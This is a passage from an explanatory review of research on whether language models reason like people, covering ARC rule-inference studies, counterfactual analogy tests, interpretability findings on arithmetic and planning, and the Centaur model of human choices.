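Accuracy includes correct grids that the solver produced with an unintended rule, and excludes grids where the solver found the intended rule but misapplied it. The first case was more common for o3 when the puzzles were presented as text. It got 76% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only 57%, so its accuracy overstates how often it found the abstraction that the puzzle was designed to test.

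In images, mistakes in applying the rule mattered more. Gemini stated the intended rule for 24% of the grids but produced the right answer for only 6% of them, and o3 and Claude also stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Models often got the size of a grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model that reads the three-by-three test grid above as three by four could correctly state that the upper bar disappears and still get no credit, because the answer has to match exactly.

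Claude's results in text don't fit this pattern. It stated the intended rule for 58% of the grids and got 55% right, so the two effects roughly canceled out. o3's accuracy was 21 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often.

### Reasoning effort and coding tools

Beger and colleagues also tested o3 at low effort and without Python. The shares in this table, again calculated from their percentages, cover all 480 grids:

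| Setting | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, low effort | 68% | 54% | 21% |
| Text, medium effort | 77% | 55% | 28% |
| Text, low effort, Python | 68% | 48% | 28% |
| Text, medium effort, Python | 76% | 57% | 29% |
| Images, low effort | 7% | 32% | 5% |
| Images, medium effort | 6% | 30% | 6% |
| Images, low effort, Python | 18% | 38% | 10% |
| Images, medium effort, Python | 29% | 40% | 19% |

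Without Python, more effort on the text puzzles raised o3's accuracy by 9 points but its share of intended rules by only 1 point. Fewer of its rules failed to fit the examples, and unintended rules became more common. With Python, the same increase in effort raised the share of intended rules by 9 points. Each setting had only one run, so it isn't clear whether extra effort generally leads o3 to the intended rule or to any rule that fits.

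Access to Python hardly affected accuracy on tasks shown as text, but at medium effort it raised accuracy on tasks shown as images from 6% to 29%. The models often used image-processing code to locate the cells. Unintended rules also became more common, rising from 6% to 19%. One possible reason is that the code turned the picture back into a table of numbers, where patterns in digits and cells are easy to find. Another is that the models read the grids more accurately, which could help them find more rules of every kind that fit the grids.

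### Do newer models change this?

Newer models solve more puzzles, but recent studies haven't sorted the models' stated rules in the same way. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a rule that works only some of the time is more likely to fail.

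They tested eight open-weight reasoning models using text input. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. A solver that always knew the intended rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten in about 60% of the puzzles.

Unintended rules could explain this inconsistency, since the rule about digits in the two-bar puzzle also works on only about half of new grids. But errors in writing out large grids could also cause it, and Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask the models for their rules or test people. Ambiguous puzzles are a less likely explanation, because the researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand, and at least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles.

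They also trained a small network from scratch on the examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and in 58% with 24. One would expect this if the network had learned partial or unintended rules from the smaller set. In the two-bar puzzle, each additional example with random colors halves the chance that a rule about digits still fits. However, more training data also helps a network in other ways.

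Stronger models had trouble using the same rule in different ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on 400 original ARC puzzles. Besides completing the usual test grid, each model had to do five things with the rule:

- write it as a computer program;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids followed it;
- make up a new pair;
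- repair a faulty pair;
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude got 84% to 89% of the usual test grids right. But Gemini passed all five additional tasks on only 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. In a set of 50 new puzzles, none of the five models passed all five tasks on more than 8% of the puzzles.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tasks. A solver with an independent 90% chance on each would do so only 59% of the time. The study didn't measure how often people pass all five, so it doesn't show that people use a rule more flexibly than these models do. The results still show that a correct grid is weak evidence that a model can use the underlying rule in other ways.

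### Changing the surface of a problem

Researchers can also test for unintended strategies without asking for rules, by keeping a problem's logic the same but changing its familiar surface, for example by using a different alphabet. Performance should drop if the solver relies on familiar patterns and stay about the same if it relies on the logic. The altered riddles instead kept the familiar wording and changed the logic.

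The best-known dispute over this method concerns letter-string analogies, such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most kinds of these problems. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, disputed this after GPT-3 did worse with a shuffled alphabet.

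In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and models the same problems with altered alphabets. In one alphabet, e and m trade places, so e comes after l. If the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, i j k l should become i j k e. Other alphabets moved more letters or replaced them with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones. On the hardest problems, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

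Lewis and Mitchell also used number puzzles in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three table. These were the results when they moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right, or replaced the digits with symbols:

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

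Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets had tested counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate the current one in a list. Language models of the time were bad at this, as GPT-4's trouble counting 29 letters also suggests. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. It did equally well with a new alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers.

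This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the analogies once it had help with counting. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 solved them as people do, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't need code to find a letter in a list. Trouble with counting also doesn't explain why the models did so much worse when the blank moved. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to predict. That could have made the original version unusually easy for them.

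These models are now old, and Lewis and Mitchell didn't let them write out their reasoning. Beger and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, on the original ARC puzzles and a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves the puzzles' logic unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

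Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models depend on the usual digits. Alternatively, a row of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to split into cells. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the original puzzles when symbols replaced the digits, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its success. The experiment had no human participants, but the change would not affect people who see the grids as colors.

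### Are the stated rules the ones models use?

A model's stated rule may be no more faithful to how it solved a puzzle than its reasoning trace is. Beger and colleagues found that, for every model, the stated rule matched the model's output grid in over 90% of cases, in both text and images. But a match doesn't show that the model used the stated rule, because different rules often produce the same grid. In the two-bar puzzle, a model could remove the bar with the lower digit and then write that the upper bar disappears. The grid would match that description whenever the upper bar had the lower digit.

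Better evidence is that the models were right more often when they stated the intended rule. According to the published percentages for text, o3 got 96% of the grids right when it stated the intended rule and 55% when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Such large differences would be unlikely if the rules had nothing to do with how the models solved the puzzles. Harder puzzles could still account for part of the differences, by leading models both to state unintended rules and to make more mistakes.

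*PotARCin* provides some contrary evidence. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but failed another task with the same rule, its answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Most of these failures therefore didn't come from following the rule the model had written down. However, the model did each task in a separate session and had to infer the rule again, so it may have arrived at a different rule, as o3, Claude and Gemini often did when they repeated a puzzle.

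### Do people use shortcuts too?

People also use unintended rules, as their mistakes in the ARC study by LeGris and co-authors showed. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) describes how people sometimes generalize a rule wrongly on similar puzzles. In the letter-string experiments, 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, as did 46% of GPT-4's errors when it could run code. For example, if x k l y w becomes x y l k w in a shuffled alphabet, the intended rule may be to sort the letters into that alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works.

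The ConceptARC comparison may also have been unfair to the models, because people never saw the digits. Someone working from rows of numbers might notice that the lower number always disappears. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that this hasn't been tested, but say they are challenging the assumption that a model with a high score on the text version must be reasoning with human-like abstractions. Their evidence undermines that assumption, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the solver and how much from the format. Giving people the text version would help separate the two.

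### Can an unfamiliar rule be just as general?

A rule that no person would think of may still work on every new grid, just as padding decimals with zeros always works. One ConceptARC puzzle required removing the magenta shapes outside a container and keeping the ones inside. Gemini's rule was to erase every magenta cell next to a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The judges classified this rule as unintended because it describes connections between cells instead of objects inside a container.

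Following connected cells to the edge is a general way to find what is outside. Gemini's rule can fail because it erases only the individual cells that touch the outside area. If a solid three-by-three magenta square lay outside the container, its middle cell would touch only magenta and would remain. Erasing the whole shape whenever one of its cells touches the outside area would fix this without making the rule sound any more human.

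The label "unintended" therefore covers both rules that fail on slightly different grids and rules that would keep working. Researchers could tell them apart by keeping each puzzle's examples and adding test grids on which the competing rules give different answers. They could also reassign the color digits at random. In the two-bar puzzle, a solver that removes the upper bar would succeed under any assignment, while one that always removes the bar with the lower digit would fail on about half of the new test grids.

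## How models compute answers internally

New test grids can distinguish between two rules only if a researcher has thought of both. Researchers can study a language model more directly by recording every number in its computation, changing some of them, and running the model again.

### Finding a feature and changing it

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and artificial neurons then process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to choose the next token. Researchers search these lists for features, which are patterns that correspond to something in the text, such as a number ending in 6.

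A feature can correlate with a property of the input without affecting the model's answer. Suppose a feature is strong whenever the first of two decimals being compared is larger. The model may use this feature to choose its answer, or the feature may be a by-product. Researchers can test this by artificially strengthening the feature on a question where the first decimal is smaller. If the model now picks the first decimal as the larger one, the feature influences the answer.

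Interventions can also mislead. If several parts of a network do the same job, switching one off may change little. Forcing a feature far beyond its usual strength may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Almost any damage can make an answer wrong, so in the most convincing experiments, researchers predict which new answer the model will give.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

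*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One case is the sum 36 + 59, which the model answers without writing out any steps. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method and experiments in full.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few hundred of these features are active on any one token. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others in producing the answer.

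They found paths that run side by side. One works with rough sizes. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of about 92. Another path deals only with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that particular pair, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision, which works in a similar way.)

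To test this account, the researchers pushed individual features to the negative of their normal value:

| Feature suppressed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| First number ends in 6 | 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | 91 |
| The pair 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |

The answer 98 would fit a model that kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The better evidence is that suppressing a last-digit feature weakened the rest of that path and left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse.

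The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in text that wasn't written as a sum, such as a list of references where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Comparison with column addition

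A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper starts with 6 + 9 = 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The child can't finish the tens column until the units have produced the carry. The computation traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku has no separate carrying step. Its rough estimate of the sum already includes the effect of the carry, since 36 and 59 add up to more than 90.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced that conversation too and found the same features behind the 95 as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The model gave this explanation after its answer. A reasoning model that writes out the carrying before answering may use the written digits,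 so this case doesn't settle how reliable reasoning traces are.

Column addition is only one of the ways people add. To add 36 and 59 mentally, someone might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Most adults know 6 + 9 by heart, and many would notice that an answer of 85 was too small, so recall and estimation are both familiar human strategies. Working out a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel, then combining them, seems less human. However, the researchers compared the model with textbook methods and did not test people, some of whom may do something similar without being able to report it.

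A model that answers at once also differs from people in doing no extra work on harder sums. Every sum passes through the same layers, so 47 + 38, which needs a carry, takes no more steps than 42 + 35. A model can do extra work on carrying only by writing more, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Hu and Wang's study.

### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

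In all three, a number's position on a line and on four circles captures much of what the model uses to add it. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For a number *a*, the description consists of *a* itself together with

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which makes nine values. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting shape a helix, because a point that moves along a line while going around a circle traces a spiral.

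Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On the circle that repeats every 10, 0 is at the top and each increase of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, start with their positions on this circle. 36 is at 216 degrees, the same place as 6 or 46, and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Both circles put 95 and 195 in the same place, so the line is needed to tell them apart.

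To test whether models use this description, the researchers ran each model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state at that number with the nine-value description of the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2 points. Copying in the complete state for the right number raised it by 8.3, and a description of the same size built from powers of the number raised it by only 3.1. The circles fitted less well in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

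When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads in its middle layers move the helices representing those numbers to the last token of the sum. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the answer, and later layers convert it into an output token. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices into one, but they suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

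The method has been compared to people's use of decimal digits, because the last digit also repeats every 10 numbers. Both split a number into repeating parts, but people doing column addition then work through those parts one at a time.

### Many narrow rules

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), described the same kind of computation quite differently. It examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four arithmetic operations, and found that many followed narrow rules. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responded because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to properties such as an even first number. Each raised the score of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but their combined effect was enough for the model to produce it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

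In one study, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behavior on the problems tested. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because other rules favored the right answer.

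Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they offer two accounts of the same networks. The accounts are largely compatible. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule and also picks out one position on the circle that repeats every 10. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fit both accounts, and some that circles can't describe, such as features for sums that begin with particular digits.

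Researchers still disagree about whether the parts add up to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model follows a single procedure, in which it rotates the circles and reads off the result, while Nikankin and colleagues think it uses an unordered collection of rules with no general method behind them. Knowing how neurons turn two numbers into their sum could settle the question, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that step. They acknowledge that the circles may be one of several methods working together.

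Neither account describes a method close to column addition, but the models in these two studies could not easily have used it, because they receive a number such as 36 as one token and column addition depends on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that receives numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Counting with and without written reasoning

Written reasoning can change how a model uses the information it is given. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven small open models a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, with the two targets split roughly 22 to 18. A solver can answer correctly by keeping a single tally, adding 1 for one target and subtracting 1 for the other.

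To find out which letters affected the answer, the researchers borrowed a method from studies of decisions in people and animals. They fitted the equation

*y* = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + ε

where *y* is how strongly the model favors the first target at the end, and *xᵢ* is 1 if letter *i* was the first target, −1 if it was the second and 0 otherwise. The weight *wᵢ* measures how much a letter in that position sways the answer, *b* is a general preference for one target, and ε is noise. A solver that counts correctly gives every position the same weight.

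When the models answered immediately, they did about as badly as guessing. The last few letters had by far the most weight, and those in the middle had very little. When the models reasoned in writing first, they did better, and all the letters had nearly equal weight.

In the four models where the researchers could measure attention, it remained concentrated on the first and last letters when the models answered after reasoning, rather than spreading evenly over all the letters. In the reasoning traces they examined, the models went through the letters again, wrote down counts, and then drew on those counts for the answer. The traces also grew much longer as the number of letters increased. This suggests that writing creates a tally the model didn't have before. But the researchers chose these traces as illustrations and did not alter the written counts to see whether the answer changed.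 A model might also have a tally already and need the written steps to use it.

A person would probably update a tally as each letter arrived. The models had no chance to do this in writing, because the researchers filled in "WAIT" as the reply to every letter but the last. The models could recount at the end because the whole conversation was still available to them, unlike someone who had only heard the letters. Xue and colleagues tested no people, so their study shows how reasoning changes a model's strategy but not how close that strategy is to a human one. The models they tested were also far smaller than the leading ones. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and co-authors found that a commercial model does count internally, keeping a running count of characters to predict where a line of text will break.

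### Intermediate steps and plans

Other computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like what a person would describe. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person who didn't know the answer by heart would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that Austin is its capital. The model answered "Austin" without writing down an intermediate step, but inside the network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

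The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the researchers could predict the new answer even though it appears nowhere in the question. The model also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so it was combining two routes. A person who has often heard the two cities mentioned together might do the same.

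The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" before the line began, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

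Choosing the rhyme first and writing toward it also makes sense for a human poet. But the researchers found planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features they identified may have missed some of the words.

### Symbolic structure

In algebra, logic and grammar, the arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but mean different things. According to a traditional theory in cognitive science, people handle this by manipulating symbols, which are separate units that can occupy different positions in a structure. Neural networks have only lists of numbers, and simply adding the lists for three words gives the same total in any order.

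In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models solve this problem by a method that co-author Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. The method represents each word and each role, such as subject or object, as a list of numbers. The network multiplies every number for a word by every number for its role, which produces a grid for each word, and then adds the grids together.

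In a made-up example, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so it can be left out:

| Sentence | Adding the words alone | Multiplying by roles first |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1), (1, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 2), (3, 1) |

The researchers fitted an equation of this form to the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B on six tasks, including arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short computer programs and turning sentences into the passive. For each problem, they then replaced the model's states in every layer with those given by the equation. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and the largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

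The equation also let them edit one part of a problem. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the pattern for 3 in its position and added the pattern for 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time, as did edits that moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

In a harder test, the researchers fitted the equation without certain combinations, such as a particular word as the subject, and checked whether it still handled them. It performed well above chance on every task except arithmetic. The failure on arithmetic may mean that the model represents a number in a given position partly as a single unit, instead of combining a general "3" with a general position. That would fit the many narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, though noise could also explain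 the failure.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that models are approximately symbolic. Their results are more informative about how the model stores a problem than about how it solves one, because the equation describes the stored states but not what later layers do with them. The researchers also had to propose the roles themselves. They caution against using the findings to make strong claims about the brain without recordings from it.

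This structure also appeared in small networks that had learned only to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, without any human text, which is another reason to doubt that it is specifically human. A description without positions worked well for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. The structure therefore seems to appear when a task requires it, and people and models may share it for that reason alone.

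Researchers also dispute whether human thought is symbolic. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some of the best evidence for symbols in the mind, people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, is weaker now that neural networks show similar abilities. The blog post *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people aren't born manipulating symbols but learn to do it with effort. If so, the processing in an approximately symbolic model might resemble learned algebra more than human thought in general.

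### How much these methods explain

The traced examples cover a very small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic's post about the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

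The substitute network is one source of error. For a small 18-layer test model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute's reconstruction of the neurons' output had an error of about 22%. The researchers can correct for such errors on a given prompt, but the corrections have no interpretation. The method also takes the attention heads' behavior as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

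Each trace explains the choice of a single token. That is enough when the answer is "95" or "Austin", but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a full account would have to explain how it chose each one.

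## What a model trained to predict human choices shows

Most studies of human-like problem solving test how closely a model built for another purpose resembles people. Researchers can also train a model to resemble people, as He-Yueya and co-authors did on a small scale with students' exam answers. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but psychologists disagree about whether it reveals anything about how people think.

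### How Centaur learned

The training data, called Psych-101, consist entirely of text transcripts of participants' sessions, including the instructions, what the person saw, each response and any feedback. In one experiment, people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. A typical line describes a tree in the North garden with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1, then records that the person pressed J to reject it and got 0 points.

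Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added small sets of new ones, called adapters, throughout the network. Where a layer had turned its input *X* into *XW*, with *W* a large table of numbers, it now produced

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the adapter's two narrow tables, and α sets how much they contribute. If *W* had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would hold 64 million numbers. *L*₁ would have 8,000 rows and 8 columns, *L*₂ would have 8 rows and 8,000 columns, and together they would hold 128,000 numbers. Across the whole network, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

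During training, the model read each transcript and predicted the next token. Whenever it came to a person's response, the software adjusted the adapters to make that response more probable. Errors on the rest of the text didn't count, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word their instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. Longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new data.

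### Predicting new people

The measure of fit is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ

Here *T* is the number of choices, and *p*ₜ is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice on trial *t*. Lower scores are better. Perfect prediction scores 0, and splitting the probability evenly between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. On these people's choices, Centaur scored 0.44, which is what a model would get by always giving the person's choice a probability of 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (equivalent to 56%), and existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of tasks, scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

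The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but the cognitive models in this comparison used a single set of parameters for everyone. Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices, so it could adapt to them.

### New stories, structures and subjects

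Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a variant of the two-step task, in which a person first chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. On the planet, the person chooses between two aliens, who may give them treasure. Suppose a spaceship goes to the planet it rarely visits, and the person finds treasure there. A model-free learner, who simply repeats rewarded choices, will take the same spaceship again. A model-based learner, who considers where each spaceship usually goes, will take the other one because it is more likely to reach that planet.

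Psych-101 includes this task with spaceships, and the new version had magic carpets instead. A second test, Maggie's farm, had people choose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. These were the scores:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets (new story) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
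| Maggie's farm (new structure) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logic questions (new subject) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | 1.61 with five options |

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) makes such scores easier to compare by converting them to (ln *k* − NLL)/ln *k*, where *k* is the number of options. The result is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On the carpet task, Centaur scores 0.26 and the cognitive model 0.12.

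The carpet result is good evidence that Centaur can predict choices when a task's story is new. Maggie's farm is weaker evidence that it can do so when the task's structure is new, because Psych-101 contains similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The cognitive model was also a weak baseline there, since its parameters came from a two-option task.

The logic result is hard to interpret. Law school admission questions normally have five options, and if all the responses were answers to such questions, Centaur predicted them no better than giving each option equal probability would. Its advantage over Llama could then come just from being less confident in wrong predictions.

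In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) on tasks that were not in its training data. This is a small effect by the usual conventions, but it shows that some of what Centaur learned carries over to new experiments.

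### Brain activity and response times

In the Nature study that introduced Centaur, Binz and colleagues also used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear equation that predicted brain activity from a model's internal states, then tested it on held-back scans. Centaur's internal states predicted the activity better than Llama's did, even though Centaur's training included no brain data. On scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was barely significant overall and not significant in any single layer.

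The predictions for the two-step task were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one people used to press the keys. Centaur's developers acknowledge that its success at predicting choices may explain this. A model that can predict which key a person will press can also predict some of the brain activity behind the movement, even if nothing in the model resembles the thinking behind the choice. But Centaur also predicted activity better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in processing rewards, and hand movements explain that result less easily.

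The researchers also tested whether Centaur could predict response times. By Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which response to give. They therefore calculated how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the options and used this to predict nearly 4 million response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation using Centaur, 75% using Llama and 77% using the cognitive models.

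*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that this measure is calculated entirely from Centaur's choice probabilities, so a model trained to match people's choices should do well on it. That seems right. The result shows that Centaur can predict which choices people find uncertain, but not that it processes them for longer, since every choice passes through the same layers.

### Improving a theory of one task

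Centaur has also helped researchers find a better theory. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain people's choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

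The researchers turned this into a formal model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The suggested rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was supported by a more reliable expert.

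The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

value = σ × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

In one problem, only the best expert liked product A, and only the second- and third-best experts liked product B. The strict rule picks B, by two ratings to one. In the new formula, A is worth 1 whatever σ is, and B is worth 0.75σ + 2(1 − σ), so the formula picks A if σ is above 0.8. This model, which a person can read, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

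The new rule, unlike Centaur, is a theory at Marr's algorithmic level. Centaur showed which of the choices that looked like noise were predictable. The researchers seem to have used the same participants to find the rule and to evaluate it, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

### Predicting choices without knowing the task

Scientists disagreed about Centaur from the start. The cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called it "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. O'Grady (2025) reported other scientists' doubts in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. Much of the dispute comes from conflating three achievements that need separate tests: predicting a person's next choice, simulating a whole experiment, and reaching choices by the same process as people.

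A program can predict choices well for uninteresting reasons. Suppose someone presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A program that always gives the previous key an 80% probability will score 0.50, much better than guessing, without any information about what the keys do.

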